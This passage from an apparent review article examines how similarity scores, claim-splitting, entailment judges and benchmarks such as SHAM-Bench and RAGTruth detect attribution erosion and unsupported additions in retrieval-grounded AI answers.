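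Examples from Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that the models did not always preserve the meaning, although the paper concludes that they did so in different words. Asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, one model named the disappearance of the aviator Amelia Earhart. The summary of users' replies mentioned the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, but not Earhart, yet the similarity between the answer and the summary was 99.52%. Another model answered a question about workplace vocabulary with a list of words such as "hello", "deadline" and "feedback". Its similarity to a prose summary that contained almost none of those words was 97.95%.

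A separate entailment model classified 86–90% of the answers as neutral, meaning that the reference neither entailed nor contradicted them. The better explanation for the high cosine scores is that nearly any two English passages on roughly the same subject would have scored close to 100%. Scoring each answer against the summary for a different question would test this.

The saturation may be specific to embeddings made by averaging token embeddings from RoBERTa-large, a general language model. The search model in Kwon's test gave an unrelated sentence a score of 0.52. The study also compared answers with reference answers, not with documents given to the models, so it didn't directly measure faithfulness. The low BLEU scores may partly reflect the penalty for short texts, since the models were instructed to answer in under 50 words.

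### Thresholds on real errors

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, compared answers with their source documents. The main detector combined three scores: embedding similarity, an entailment model's score, and the share of the answer's words with no close match in the source. Sinha set the threshold for each dataset so that the detector would catch about 95% of hallucinated answers, then counted how many faithful answers it also flagged.

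| Test set | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with answers swapped between questions | 96% | 0% |
| WikiBio, biographies by GPT-3 | 97% | 50% |
| RAGTruth, answers by six models | 95% | 88% |
| HaluEval, answers by ChatGPT | 95% | 100% |

For comparison, a detector that flagged 95% of answers at random would catch 95% of the hallucinations and flag 95% of the faithful answers. The tested detector was only slightly better than that on RAGTruth and slightly worse on HaluEval. Embedding similarity alone also flagged every faithful answer in HaluEval, and a newer, larger embedding model from OpenAI did no better.

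Similarity separated good answers from bad ones perfectly on the first set because each bad answer was swapped in from another question and was therefore far from the document. In HaluEval, the wrong answers were about the right subject. On a scale where higher means less like the source, they averaged 0.33 and the faithful ones 0.30, with a wide spread in both groups. A developer who tested a detector only on swapped answers would overestimate how well it catches wrong answers that stay on topic.

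When Sinha asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge the HaluEval answers, it wrongly flagged only 7% of the faithful ones. It caught only 67% of the hallucinations, but Sinha estimates that the combined detector would have flagged about 78% of faithful answers to catch as many. The errors were evidently detectable by means other than similarity, though not every alternative worked. The entailment model Sinha tried flagged 100% of the faithful answers, and a better pair of such models flagged 57%.

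### Finding a passage is easier than judging it

Word overlap is much better at finding the passage behind an answer. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,375 questions about research papers, for which people had marked the supporting passages. Their methods included BM25, a standard search formula that scores passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. They also asked four language models to choose the passage.

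BM25 ranked a correct passage first 69% of the time, compared with 76% for the best language model, Gemma-4-26B, and 51% and 52% for two Qwen models. Random picks would have been right 3% of the time. The researchers then split the questions by how many words the answer shared with the correct passage.

| Word overlap with the right passage | BM25 | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher half | 0.886 | 0.886 |
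| Lower half | 0.494 | 0.635 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.299 | 0.529 |

BM25 measures word overlap, so it did well where overlap was high, as expected. Gemma, the language model, had no advantage there. Its whole lead came from answers that worded the passage's content differently, where finding the passage takes some understanding of the text. Gemma also did worse on these answers, so they were harder for both methods.

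Finding the right passage does not show that it supports the answer. BM25 would retrieve the minister's remark for both the eroded and expanded answers about the bridge. A passage that contradicts a claim will often rank as high as one that supports it, because it has to discuss the same drug, patients and outcome. On SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human labels, Goo and colleagues found that claims had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.064 with passages that supported them and 0.055 with passages that refuted them. A small model trained to judge support separated the two groups much better, with an average support score of 0.83 for supporting passages and 0.50 for refuting ones.

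### Where simple scores do well

Simple scores look better in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026), an audit of eight scorers on sentences that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by the cited evidence. Five were simple: Jaccard similarity, cosine similarity from two embedding models, a blend of word overlap and cosine, and BERTScore. The other three were models trained to judge entailment or support.

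The main test used AttributionBench, which has 1,610 labelled sentences from four collections of answers. The audit added HAGRID, another set of long answers with citations, and VitaminC, a set of short, edited claims for fact-checking. The results below are AUROC values, which give the probability that a measure scores a random supported sentence higher than a random unsupported one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

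| Dataset | Jaccard | Cosine (MiniLM) | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
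| VitaminC (edited claims) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The first four rows make up AttributionBench. The five scorers average between 0.70 and 0.77 across them, with BERTScore at 0.75 and MiniCheck, a purpose-built support checker, at 0.77. These averages fit the audit's observation that simple and trained scorers have overlapping confidence intervals on this kind of data, but the scorers differ widely on individual datasets. The entailment model beat Jaccard by 0.27 on AttributedQA but scored close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore beat it by 0.38.

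The reason for that collapse is unclear. Length may contribute, since LFQA has about 320 words of evidence per sentence and older entailment models learned mostly from short texts. But the model still did badly when it could read more of the evidence, and the differences between datasets remained among passages of similar length.

The audit's main conclusion is that no scorer stayed close to the best on all four AttributionBench datasets. When the scorer with the best average on three of them was used on the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.17 lower than that of the best scorer for that dataset. Across eight further datasets, four scorers each came first at least once. Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, did not collapse on any of the four main datasets, scoring from 0.73 to 0.92, but it cost about 100 times as much and gave no usable score for 15% of the items.

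The audit also tested whether similar wording causes these scores to rank the wrong passage first. For each sentence of a reference answer, the researchers mixed the passages for that question with five decoys, which were the passages from other questions that shared the most words with the sentence. A scorer failed if it ranked a decoy first. Over 1,309 sentences, word overlap failed 22.5% of the time and embedding similarity 6.6%. In a smaller sample, an entailment model failed 41.5% of the time, perhaps because many sentences combined several passages, so no single passage entailed them.

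Embeddings do well on this test because they are sensitive to topic, and the decoys share words with the sentence but are about a different topic. Drift is harder for them to detect because a drifted answer is on the same topic as its source but asserts something different.

This also helps explain how simple scores can do fairly well in the audit and still miss drift. AttributionBench labels each sentence only as supported or not. Many of its unsupported sentences may cite a page that contains little of the claimed content, and word overlap is low in those cases. If so, a scorer could reach an AUROC of 0.8 without detecting any sentence that dropped a "may" from its source. The audit cannot confirm this, because the labels do not distinguish kinds of failure.

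Of the six datasets, VitaminC is probably the closest to subtle drift, because its claims are short and edited. The five simple scorers all got between 0.60 and 0.63 on it, and the three trained scorers got between 0.81 and 0.89. According to the audit, this is a result from one dataset, which also differs from the others in subject and style. A better test would take supported sentences, remove the speaker or hedge from half of them, and run all eight scorers on the full set.

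### What overlap is still good for

Exact matching is the right way to check a quotation. Zhang and colleagues looked for quotes in the clinical guidelines with a program that needed no language model. A quote with one word changed would fail because every word has to match, whereas ROUGE averages over the words. The claim beside the quote still needs a separate check.

The same approach can be useful for names, dates and figures. If an answer gives a dose of 10 mg and "10" appears nowhere in the documents, someone should look at it. This check will raise false alarms, such as when an answer works out George Harrison's age from two dates. It will also miss errors where the answer attaches the right number to the wrong drug.

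A program could also compare hedges by listing the hedging words in the source passage and checking that the answer has at least one. It would need a long list of hedging words to avoid flagging a paraphrase that replaces "may" with "could". Truong and colleagues collected 134 single words and 45 phrases for their training data. They point out that a sentence can express doubt without any of these words, as in "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship". A word list could catch the lost "may" in the answer about the bridge, but would miss the loss of doubt in a summary of that sentence.

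Similarity is most useful for choosing which passages to check. Checking every claim against every passage is slow, and BM25 or an embedding search can reduce hundreds of passages to a handful. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), an embedding model matched summary sentences to their sources better than an entailment model did, although the embedding model was also larger. When a citation looks wrong, Goo and colleagues use BM25 to find another passage, and the system changes the citation only if the new passage passes a support checker.

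## How claim-by-claim support checking works

A support checker decides whether a given text supports a claim. A whole answer is usually too mixed for a single verdict, since one paragraph may contain nine sound claims and an invented one. Many systems therefore check an answer in five steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The answer | Short claims |
| Restore context | A claim and the text around it | A claim that makes sense by itself |
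| Find evidence | The claim and the documents | A few passages |
| Judge | The claim and the passages | A verdict, such as "supported" |
| Combine | All the verdicts | A score for the answer |

Much of this procedure comes from fact-checking, where the goal is to determine whether a claim is true and it often doesn't matter who made it. Checking an answer against its sources requires knowing who made each claim, but some standard techniques discard that information.

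### Splitting the answer into claims

A language model usually splits the answer into individual claims, a step known as claim decomposition. It would split "The bridge opened in 1962 and carries 9,000 vehicles a day" into one claim about the opening and another about the traffic.

Splitting a text into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which divides into one claim per state but could also yield "California exists". *Molecular Facts* (2024) reports that different methods average between 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography.

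Splitting a sentence into very small claims distorts the results. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which FActScore, an influential method from 2023, split a sentence about Harrison Ford's birth into pieces that included "1942 is a year" and "July is a month". Such trivial claims inflate the score if it is the share of claims that are supported. If every claim has to pass, each one is another chance for the checker to make a mistake, and in this case it rejected a correct sentence.

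Splitting can also remove the attribution that the check is meant to test. Suppose an answer says "The mayor said the bridge may be unsafe", but the source attributes this to the minister. A careless splitter might produce "The mayor made a statement" and "The bridge may be unsafe". If the source quotes the mayor on another subject, both claims could pass, and the check would miss the misattribution. The same split can also make a faithful answer fail, because a strict judge will reject "The bridge may be unsafe" if the source only reports the minister's opinion.

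Some methods deliberately separate a statement from its speaker. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (2023) describes a system that breaks long sentences into short ones. It labels a reported statement as "core" and the speaker as "context", on the grounds that the statement is more meaningful than the fact that somebody made it. The system links the two, so the attribution is lost only if a checker reads the core sentences alone.

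Splitting an answer into claims can drop conditions just as easily. "The bridge will close if the river rises again" can become "The bridge will close", which the source doesn't support even though the original sentence was faithful to it. If the answer had stated the wrong condition, dropping it would hide the error.

A list of claims can keep every name from the original text but lose who said what. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) counts a name or date as preserved if at least one claim contains it. By that measure, "Senator Lee spoke at the hearing" and "The app is dangerous" preserve the senator's name, although neither claim connects the senator with the warning.

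### Checking the splitter's work

Magomere and colleagues address these problems more directly. Their prompt tells the splitter to treat "X says Y" as a fact about what X said, even if Y is speculative. Before splitting a sentence, the model has to identify any attributions, causes, conditions and other relationships in it. A second language model then checks each claim, and the results help train the splitter. A claim scores zero unless it is a complete sentence with one verifiable statement. The other checks have different weights:

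| Check | Question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant for retrieval | Could a reader find the right evidence from this claim alone? | 0.40 |
| Explicit references | Does it name people, things and events clearly? | 0.30 |
| Sufficient qualifiers | Does it include any time, condition, scope or attribution it depends on? | 0.15 |
| No ungrounded additions | Does it avoid adding anything to the original text? | 0.15 |

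A claim that no longer names its speaker but passes every other check still scores 0.85. That may be acceptable in training, where the score is one signal among several. A system for detecting attribution erosion should instead reject any claim that fails the qualifier check and split the sentence again.

The last two checks compare the claim with the answer, the user's question and the surrounding text, but not with the source. If an answer has already reduced the minister's remark to "The bridge is unsafe", that claim correctly passes the qualifier check because the splitter has reproduced the answer accurately. A closure that the answer invented passes the additions check for the same reason. These checks prevent the splitter from introducing drift, but the judge still has to find any drift already in the answer.

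Other splitting instructions can let drift go undetected. Magomere and colleagues tell the splitter to skip speculation with no named speaker. This makes sense in fact-checking because such statements are hard to prove or disprove. But if an answer drops the minister as the source and keeps the hedge, the claim becomes "The bridge may be unsafe," and the splitter might skip it even though it is the sentence that needs checking.

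Support checking can miss expansion in a similar way. Claimify, the splitter that Metropolitansky and Larson built, removes anything it classifies as unverifiable, such as "iconic" in a sentence about the American flag. It might also remove "landmark" from "a landmark study found fewer falls", so nobody would check whether the source supports that description. Claimify also sets aside sentences it cannot disambiguate, such as one in which John stresses how much executives helped him over the years, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The point about mentorship could be John's own, and it is an expansion only if the writer added it.

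Metropolitansky and Larson tested several splitters, including Claimify, VeriScore and DnD, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. About 99% of Claimify's and VeriScore's claims followed from the answer, compared with 89% of DnD's. But VeriScore's claims covered only 56% of the verifiable details in the sentences tested, while Claimify's covered 88% and DnD's 92%. A splitter can therefore produce claims that nearly all follow from the answer and still leave much of the answer unchecked.

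Splitting a sentence into smaller claims does not always help. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy as a judge and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each small claim comes with its own matching evidence and the verdicts on those claims are reliable. Otherwise, it can make no difference or do harm. It seems safer to check a short sentence whole if it has one speaker and one statement.

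### Restoring the missing context

Many claims do not make sense out of context. "It is unsafe after the flood" must be rewritten as "The bridge is unsafe after the flood" before anyone can look for evidence. This rewriting is a practical version of the explicature in Rashkin and colleagues' test.

A claim can need more context even when it looks complete. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which a guest, John Smith, supports government regulations. A checker given only the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and call the claim false. They suggest checking each claim twice, once as written and once with all the available context, to see whether the missing context changes the verdict.

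When a claim loses its context, the checker can rely on the wrong evidence even if the verdict stays the same. A splitter might take a sentence that calls someone named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies and extract "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a man named Miller who designs buildings, and the checker could mark the claim as supported.

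Restoring context can also introduce errors if the model guesses. Claimify puts inferred words in brackets so that a later step can treat them with caution. The model that restores context should receive the answer and the question, but probably not the source documents. If the documents showed that the minister had made the remark about the bridge, the model might add the minister back to the claim and hide the fact that the answer had dropped the attribution.

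### Finding the evidence

The simplest method is to check each claim against the passage it cites. A system can also search all the documents the answering model received, which helps distinguish claims that cite the wrong passage from claims that none of the documents support.

A test of faithfulness has to check claims against only the documents the model received. Magomere and colleagues instead look for evidence in Wikipedia or Google results, because they want to know whether claims are true.

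Passage length also affects the result. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) cut documents into three-sentence windows and score each window against the claim. This makes it easier to find a relevant detail in a long document, but the window may exclude words that change the detail's meaning. Suppose an article introduces a list of the minister's worries and says "The bridge is unsafe" five sentences later. In a short window, the minister's view looks like the newspaper's own statement, and an answer that drops the attribution appears fully supported. Dey and Collomosse use the label "undercutter" when a passage supports a claim on its own but its context or a missing condition defeats that support.

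### Three kinds of judge

**Entailment classifiers** estimate the probability that the evidence entails the claim. Many also estimate the probability that the evidence contradicts the claim and the probability that it does neither. They usually take less compute than a large language model, but they output only probabilities, so a user who sees a low score cannot tell whether the claim omits the speaker, drops a "may" or adds an invented detail.

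**Prompted language models** receive the claim, the evidence and written instructions, and can explain their verdicts. The instructions can define how strict to be, for example by telling the model to treat a missing speaker as an error. Zhang and colleagues used such a model in their clinical study. However, the result can depend on the wording and format of the prompt.

Metropolitansky and Larson preferred a prompted model to an entailment classifier for checking whether their extracted claims followed from the answer. On 80 claims, the prompted model disagreed with the researchers' labels 5 times, while the classifier disagreed 32 times in one configuration and 12 in another. This was a small test of the splitting step, so it doesn't show how well either method would detect drift from a source.

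Even a specialised model can pass a claim that the evidence doesn't fully support. In one of Magomere and colleagues' examples, an answer stated that Howard Taylor "attended" the Royal College of Surgeons, where he received three high honours. The evidence described him as a Fellow of the college and mentioned the honours, but not attendance. The checker passed the claim because it treated the fellowship as proof of attendance.

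A detector that marks unsupported words typically reads the documents and the answer together and estimates whether the documents support each token. If the documents support everything except the closure in "The minister said the bridge may be unsafe after the flood and will close", the detector would ideally highlight "and will close". The user can see what to remove, and the answer doesn't have to be split into claims first.

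Highlighting words works much better for expansion than for erosion, because missing words can't be highlighted. In "The bridge is unsafe after the flood", a detector could mark "is" as too strong, but no word in the answer corresponds to the missing attribution to the minister. The detector would need to mark the whole sentence or suggest an insertion.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) combines error marking with a more careful form of splitting. It represents a claim as a core fact with qualifiers, such as its time, place, cause or source. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", the core fact is the population, and the two qualifiers are the date and the exclusion. A language model judges the complete claim and marks the part that is wrong. The score counts the core and each qualifier separately, so a wrong year would lose one point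 out of three instead of making the whole claim count as wrong.

This works well when the answer names the wrong speaker, since the judge can mark the mayor's name and leave the rest. But if the answer names nobody, the judge has no source qualifier to mark. Partial credit may also be too generous for news or medicine. An answer that attributes the minister's warning to the mayor would get one of its two points, but a journalist could not print it.

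### Combining the verdicts

The system then combines its verdicts on individual claims into a judgement of the sentence or the whole answer. One common rule is to pass a sentence only if every claim in it passes. Another is to report the share of claims that passed.

Magomere and colleagues use the strict rule for short texts. For full responses, they take the harmonic mean of the claims' support probabilities and pass any response that scores above 0.5. Suppose a response contains ten claims, nine with a probability of 0.95 and an invented one with 0.20. The harmonic mean is 0.69, so the response passes. Under the strict rule with the same 0.5 cut-off for each claim, it would fail.

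Even a strict rule can miss a claim that falsely combines details from different documents. For example, one document might report that the minister visited a school on Monday, and another that engineers visited the bridge. The answer "The minister visited the bridge on Monday" has some support for who, where and when, but neither document reports that visit. Attributing one drug's results to another is the same kind of mistake.

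Dey and Collomosse tested a simple version of this approach, which split claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. On FEVER, it reduced the accuracy of one model, Gemma2-9B, from 88.7% to 61.1%. When the model also checked its evidence against the full original claim before giving a verdict, accuracy rose to 78.7%. Across all the cases where splitting had reduced accuracy, this check recovered about half of the loss. Small claims can still help locate a problem, but the final verdict should also consider the whole sentence.

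### The formulas

Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics in the research they surveyed. Several widely used ones are simple averages.

Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, introduced an automatic attribution score based on entailment. For an answer y and a set of evidence passages A, it is

Attr(y, A) = average over sentences s in y of [ max over passages e in A of NLI(e, s) ]

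Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of recognising entailment, and NLI(e, s) is the probability that passage e entails sentence s. After each sentence's missing context is restored, the score is the highest NLI(e, s) across passages for each sentence, averaged over all sentences. *PURR* (Chen, Pasupat and colleagues, 2023) later used the same formula to measure corrections to unsupported text.

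Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, introduced ALCE, which measures the citations themselves. It uses two scores:

- **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and follow from all their cited passages joined together.
- **Citation precision** is the share of citations that count as useful. A citation counts only if its sentence passes the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if the cited passage cannot support the sentence alone and the other cited passages still support it without that one.

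Because ALCE joins the passages, it can detect when two documents support a sentence only in combination. The attribution score instead requires a single passage that supports the whole sentence.

ALCE's precision score does not account for partial support, a limitation Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledge. A passage that supports half of a sentence counts as irrelevant if another cited passage supports the whole sentence. Recall is also all or nothing, so a sentence with one small unsupported addition scores the same as an entirely invented one.

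The last measure, usually called faithfulness, works on claims:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

### One answer, four scores

Suppose a system has two documents. A newspaper article says "The minister said the bridge may be unsafe after the flood. Engineers will inspect it on Monday." A council notice says "The bridge opened in 1962." The system answers:

"The bridge opened in 1962. It is unsafe after the flood. Engineers will inspect it on Monday and will close one lane."

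The answer has three sentences and four claims. The claim about safety shows attribution erosion, and the claim about the lane closure is an unsubstantiated expansion. The first sentence cites both documents, and the other two cite only the article. The entailment probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Sentence, with context restored | Article | Notice | Highest | Supported by its citations? |
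|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1962. | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Yes |
| The bridge is unsafe after the flood. | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.34 | No |
| Engineers will inspect the bridge on Monday and will close one lane. | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.12 | No |

- **Attribution score:** (0.98 + 0.34 + 0.12) ÷ 3 = 0.48.
- **Citation recall:** one of three sentences has full support, so the score is 0.33.
- **Citation precision:** only the notice, cited for the opening date, counts as useful. The article is irrelevant to that sentence, and the citations for the other two sentences fail because those sentences lack full support. The score is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25.
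- **Faithfulness:** the claims about the opening date and the inspection have support, so the score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50.

The scores for one answer range from 0.25 to 0.50 because they count different things. One borderline verdict can also change a score sharply. With a cut-off of 0.5, citation recall would have doubled to 0.67 if the classifier had given the eroded sentence a probability of 0.60.

If the first sentence had no citations, citation recall would fall to zero. The attribution score would stay at 0.48 because its calculation uses both documents regardless of what the answer cites. Faithfulness would also stay the same if its checker used both documents.

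None of these numbers distinguishes eroded claims from added ones. Restoring "The minister said" and "may" would raise faithfulness from 0.50 to 0.75, and deleting the lane closure instead would raise it to 0.67. An answer with two eroded claims and no additions would also score 0.50. A developer who saw only the average would not know whether to work on preserving speakers and hedges or on preventing additions.

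Separate labels make the difference visible:

| Claim | Speaker | Certainty | Scope | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1962. | None needed | Same | Same | None |
| The bridge is unsafe after the flood. | Lost | Raised | Same | None |
| Engineers will inspect the bridge on Monday. | None needed | Same | Same | None |
| Engineers will close one lane. | None needed | No match in source | No match in source | Lane closure |

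To fill in this table, a judge has to find the source passage corresponding to each claim in the answer, note who is speaking and how certain they are, and check whether the answer preserves both. A judge asked only "Is this claim supported?" may skip those comparisons.

Existing label sets cover only some of these faults. Zhang and colleagues' labels include additions, firmer recommendations and wider scope, but not a missing speaker. Dey and Collomosse have labels for the wrong person or event, the wrong property, and a false combination of facts, but none specifically for a lost speaker or hedge.

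### Scoring well by saying little

All four scores measure a form of precision, because they assess what the answer includes and ignore what it omits. If the answer about the bridge had stopped after its first sentence and cited only the notice, its citation scores and faithfulness would have been perfect, but it would not have helped someone who wanted to know whether to cross. Similarly, Gao, Dai and colleagues point out that an editing system could reach 100% attribution by replacing an answer with the text of any retrieved document.

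*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) measures omissions using data from Formula 1 motor racing. For each decision, such as when to change tyres, a program could list all the facts that a good explanation should include. Santillana could therefore calculate both recall, the share of relevant facts that the model stated correctly, and precision, the share of the model's claims that the data supported. The F1 score, which is unrelated to Formula 1, combines the two.

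Six leading models explained a sample of 207 decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Two of them show how much the ranking could change:

| Model and language | Precision | Recall | F1 score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3, Portuguese | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Portuguese | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4.3, English | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8.9 |
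| Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 8.2 |

In Portuguese, Grok had the highest precision of the six models but the lowest F1 score, while Claude had the lowest precision but the highest F1 score. Claude's lead in F1 was large, but Grok was only slightly behind the other four models, which scored between 0.62 and 0.65.

The paper's abstract highlights Grok's fall from first to last but omits that it happened only in Portuguese. In English, Grok had the best F1 score of the six models, and Claude, the most precise, came second. The English comparison is also less reliable, because a content filter blocked 71 of Grok's questions. The broader finding is better supported, because the models' order by precision differed from their order by F1 score in all three languages. In a second test on weather forecasts, the most precise model was again not the most complete.

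When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact the data supported, their average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two improved.

Recall is harder to measure for most retrieval-grounded answers because nobody has a complete list of the facts that matter. For open-ended questions, Gao, Yen and colleagues approximated recall by having a language model write three short claims for each question and an entailment model check whether the answer contained them. The result depends on which claims the language model chose. High recall isn't always desirable, since someone who asks when a bridge opened does not need its full history.

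Measuring coverage could help detect erosion, though, if the list included speakers and hedges. For the bridge article, the list would include that the warning came from the minister and that the danger was only possible. The answer "The bridge is unsafe after the flood" would then miss two items, even though it contains no extra words for a detector to mark.

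## How reliably checkers catch subtle drift

Researchers test a checker by running it on answers that people have already labelled and counting how often its verdicts match the labels. The best checkers do well on some collections of answers and badly on others. The labels are incomplete, and they almost never record when an answer omits who made a claim. A checker can therefore score well without anyone knowing whether it detects attribution erosion.

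### Seven detectors and six tasks

For SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane combined 6,461 examples from six collections in which people had marked the wrong or unsupported words. The examples cover six tasks: answering questions with supplied documents, answering questions without them, describing structured data such as a business listing, summarising, translating, and writing biographies.

Five of the seven detectors tested mark individual words, and the other two, MiniCheck and AlignScore, judge whole sentences. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the detector's marked words that people also marked) with recall (the share of people's marked words that the detector found). A model trained on RAGTruth had the highest average F1 across the six tasks, at 0.518. GPT-5-mini, which received only written instructions, came second with 0.498.

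| Detector | RAGTruth questions | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Older news summaries | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 | 0.518 |
| Prompted GPT-5-mini | 0.603 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 | 0.498 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.833 | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 | 0.482 |
| FAVA | 0.695 | 0.761 | 0.310 | 0.228 | 0.381 |
| PsiloQA | 0.072 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 | 0.239 |

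The winning model, which was trained on RAGTruth, led because some of the tests resemble its training data. Two of the six tasks consist entirely of RAGTruth answers, and a third includes some. On the three tasks without any, the winner averaged 0.37 and GPT-5-mini 0.45. GPT-5-mini's scores also varied least across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 0.19 for the winner. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5-mini, which averaged only 0.425 without it.

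Trained detectors tend to mark about as much text as people had marked in their training data. Errors are rare in RAGTruth's summaries, so the model trained on them marks too little elsewhere. The PsiloQA detector tends to mark too much, because 96% of its training examples contained errors. It does well on the older news summaries, 91% of which contain a labelled error, but very badly on RAGTruth, where it marks a lot of sound text. A team whose answers are mostly sound would get many false alarms from it.

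FaithBench is probably the fairest test of how well these detectors catch subtle drift in text from language models, although its cases were chosen to be difficult. No detector scored above 0.39 on it with an ordinary prompt, and automatically tuning GPT-5-mini's prompt raised that model's score only to 0.42.

Systems that predate large language models wrote 38% of the texts, and another 41% come from RAGTruth, which uses answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Newer models probably make fewer blatant errors than these systems, so a detector that does well on these texts may do worse on current answers.

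### What GPT-5-mini missed

People marked 10,066 stretches of text as wrong or unsupported. GPT-5-mini marked at least one word in 7,542 of them (74.9%) and missed the other 2,524. Huang and Lane used a larger model, GPT-5.4, to sort the misses into five categories. The numbers below are approximate because the study gives only rounded percentages.

| Category | Share of misses | Number | What it covers |
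|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% | 1,600 | Text that people should arguably not have marked |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% | 350 | A claim made broader, stronger or more certain |
| Unsupported detail | 11% | 280 | A specific fact that the source lacks |
| Misattribution | 7% | 180 | Information credited to the wrong source, person or thing |
| Subjective language | 3% | 80 | Unsupported praise or atmosphere, such as "cozy" |

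One answer called a restaurant "casual" even though its listing gave the ambience as unknown. This is the same mistake as concluding that a drug has no side effects because the source doesn't mention any.

If GPT-5.4 sorted the cases correctly, GPT-5-mini missed only about 900 real errors, most of them subtle. The true number is probably higher. A detector gets credit for catching an error if it marks just one of the labelled words, and when GPT-5-mini marked too much, it averaged 23 extra words. The "labelling error" category also includes acceptable paraphrases and modest inferences, so GPT-5.4 could have put an answer that dropped a source's "may" there. OpenAI makes both models, and they may miss the same errors. Huang and Lane treat the proportions as approximate.

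The categories also do not clearly separate the two kinds of drift. Overgeneralisation includes both wider scope and greater certainty. Misattribution covers a wrongly named speaker but not an omitted one, which annotators cannot highlight.

### Labels that leave errors out

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that RAGTruth's labels mark far too little, whereas GPT-5.4's explanation was that the labels mark too much. The researchers relabelled all 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set. They first had a language model audit every answer, and kept the original labels where the audit matched them. They checked 70 of these cases at random and found more than 98% correct. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed the remaining 1,546 answers and settled their differences by discussion.

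They added 3,540 marked stretches of text, which roughly tripled the total. In 676 answers, the original annotators had marked nothing at all.

| Type of added error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 | 38.62% |
| Wrong number or logic | 900 | 25.42% |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 | 17.54% |
| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 | 8.08% |
| Other | 366 | 10.34% |

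Some of these errors are easy to overlook. One source reported that 100 people had fallen ill, 95 passengers and five crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another gave a plaintiff's name as Joe Doe, and the model wrote the more familiar "John Doe".

The example of an inference stated as fact is also an example of erosion. An article about whether a fraternity could sue *Rolling Stone* for defamation said it would need to establish damages, but the answer stated that the fraternity "cannot demonstrate actual financial harm". The category therefore includes some lost hedges as well as added conclusions. None of the named types covers answers that omit who made a claim, so even the new labels do not show how common that is.

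Missing labels make a detector look less precise than it is, because a real error that the annotators missed counts as a false alarm when the detector finds it. They can also inflate its recall. Suppose a set of answers contains 150 errors and annotators have labelled 60 of them. A detector marks 100 passages, of which 80 are real errors, but only 50 of those have labels. Measured against the labels, its precision is 50% and its recall is 83%, while its true precision is 80% and its true recall is 53%.

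| | By the incomplete labels | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Recall | 50 ÷ 60 = 83% | 80 ÷ 150 = 53% |

The gaps in RAGTruth's original labels probably distort scores on SHAM-Bench, which uses those labels. On an answer with no labelled errors, a detector apparently scores 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. Yu and colleagues report that relabelling multiplied the number of faulty answers by 1.68. Together with the 676 newly faulty answers, this implies that the original labels treated about 63% of the answers as clean. A detector that never marked a word would therefore score about 0.63 on RAGTruth, while GPT-5-mini averages only 0.56 across the three RAGTruth tasks. Some of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms were probably errors that the annotators had missed.

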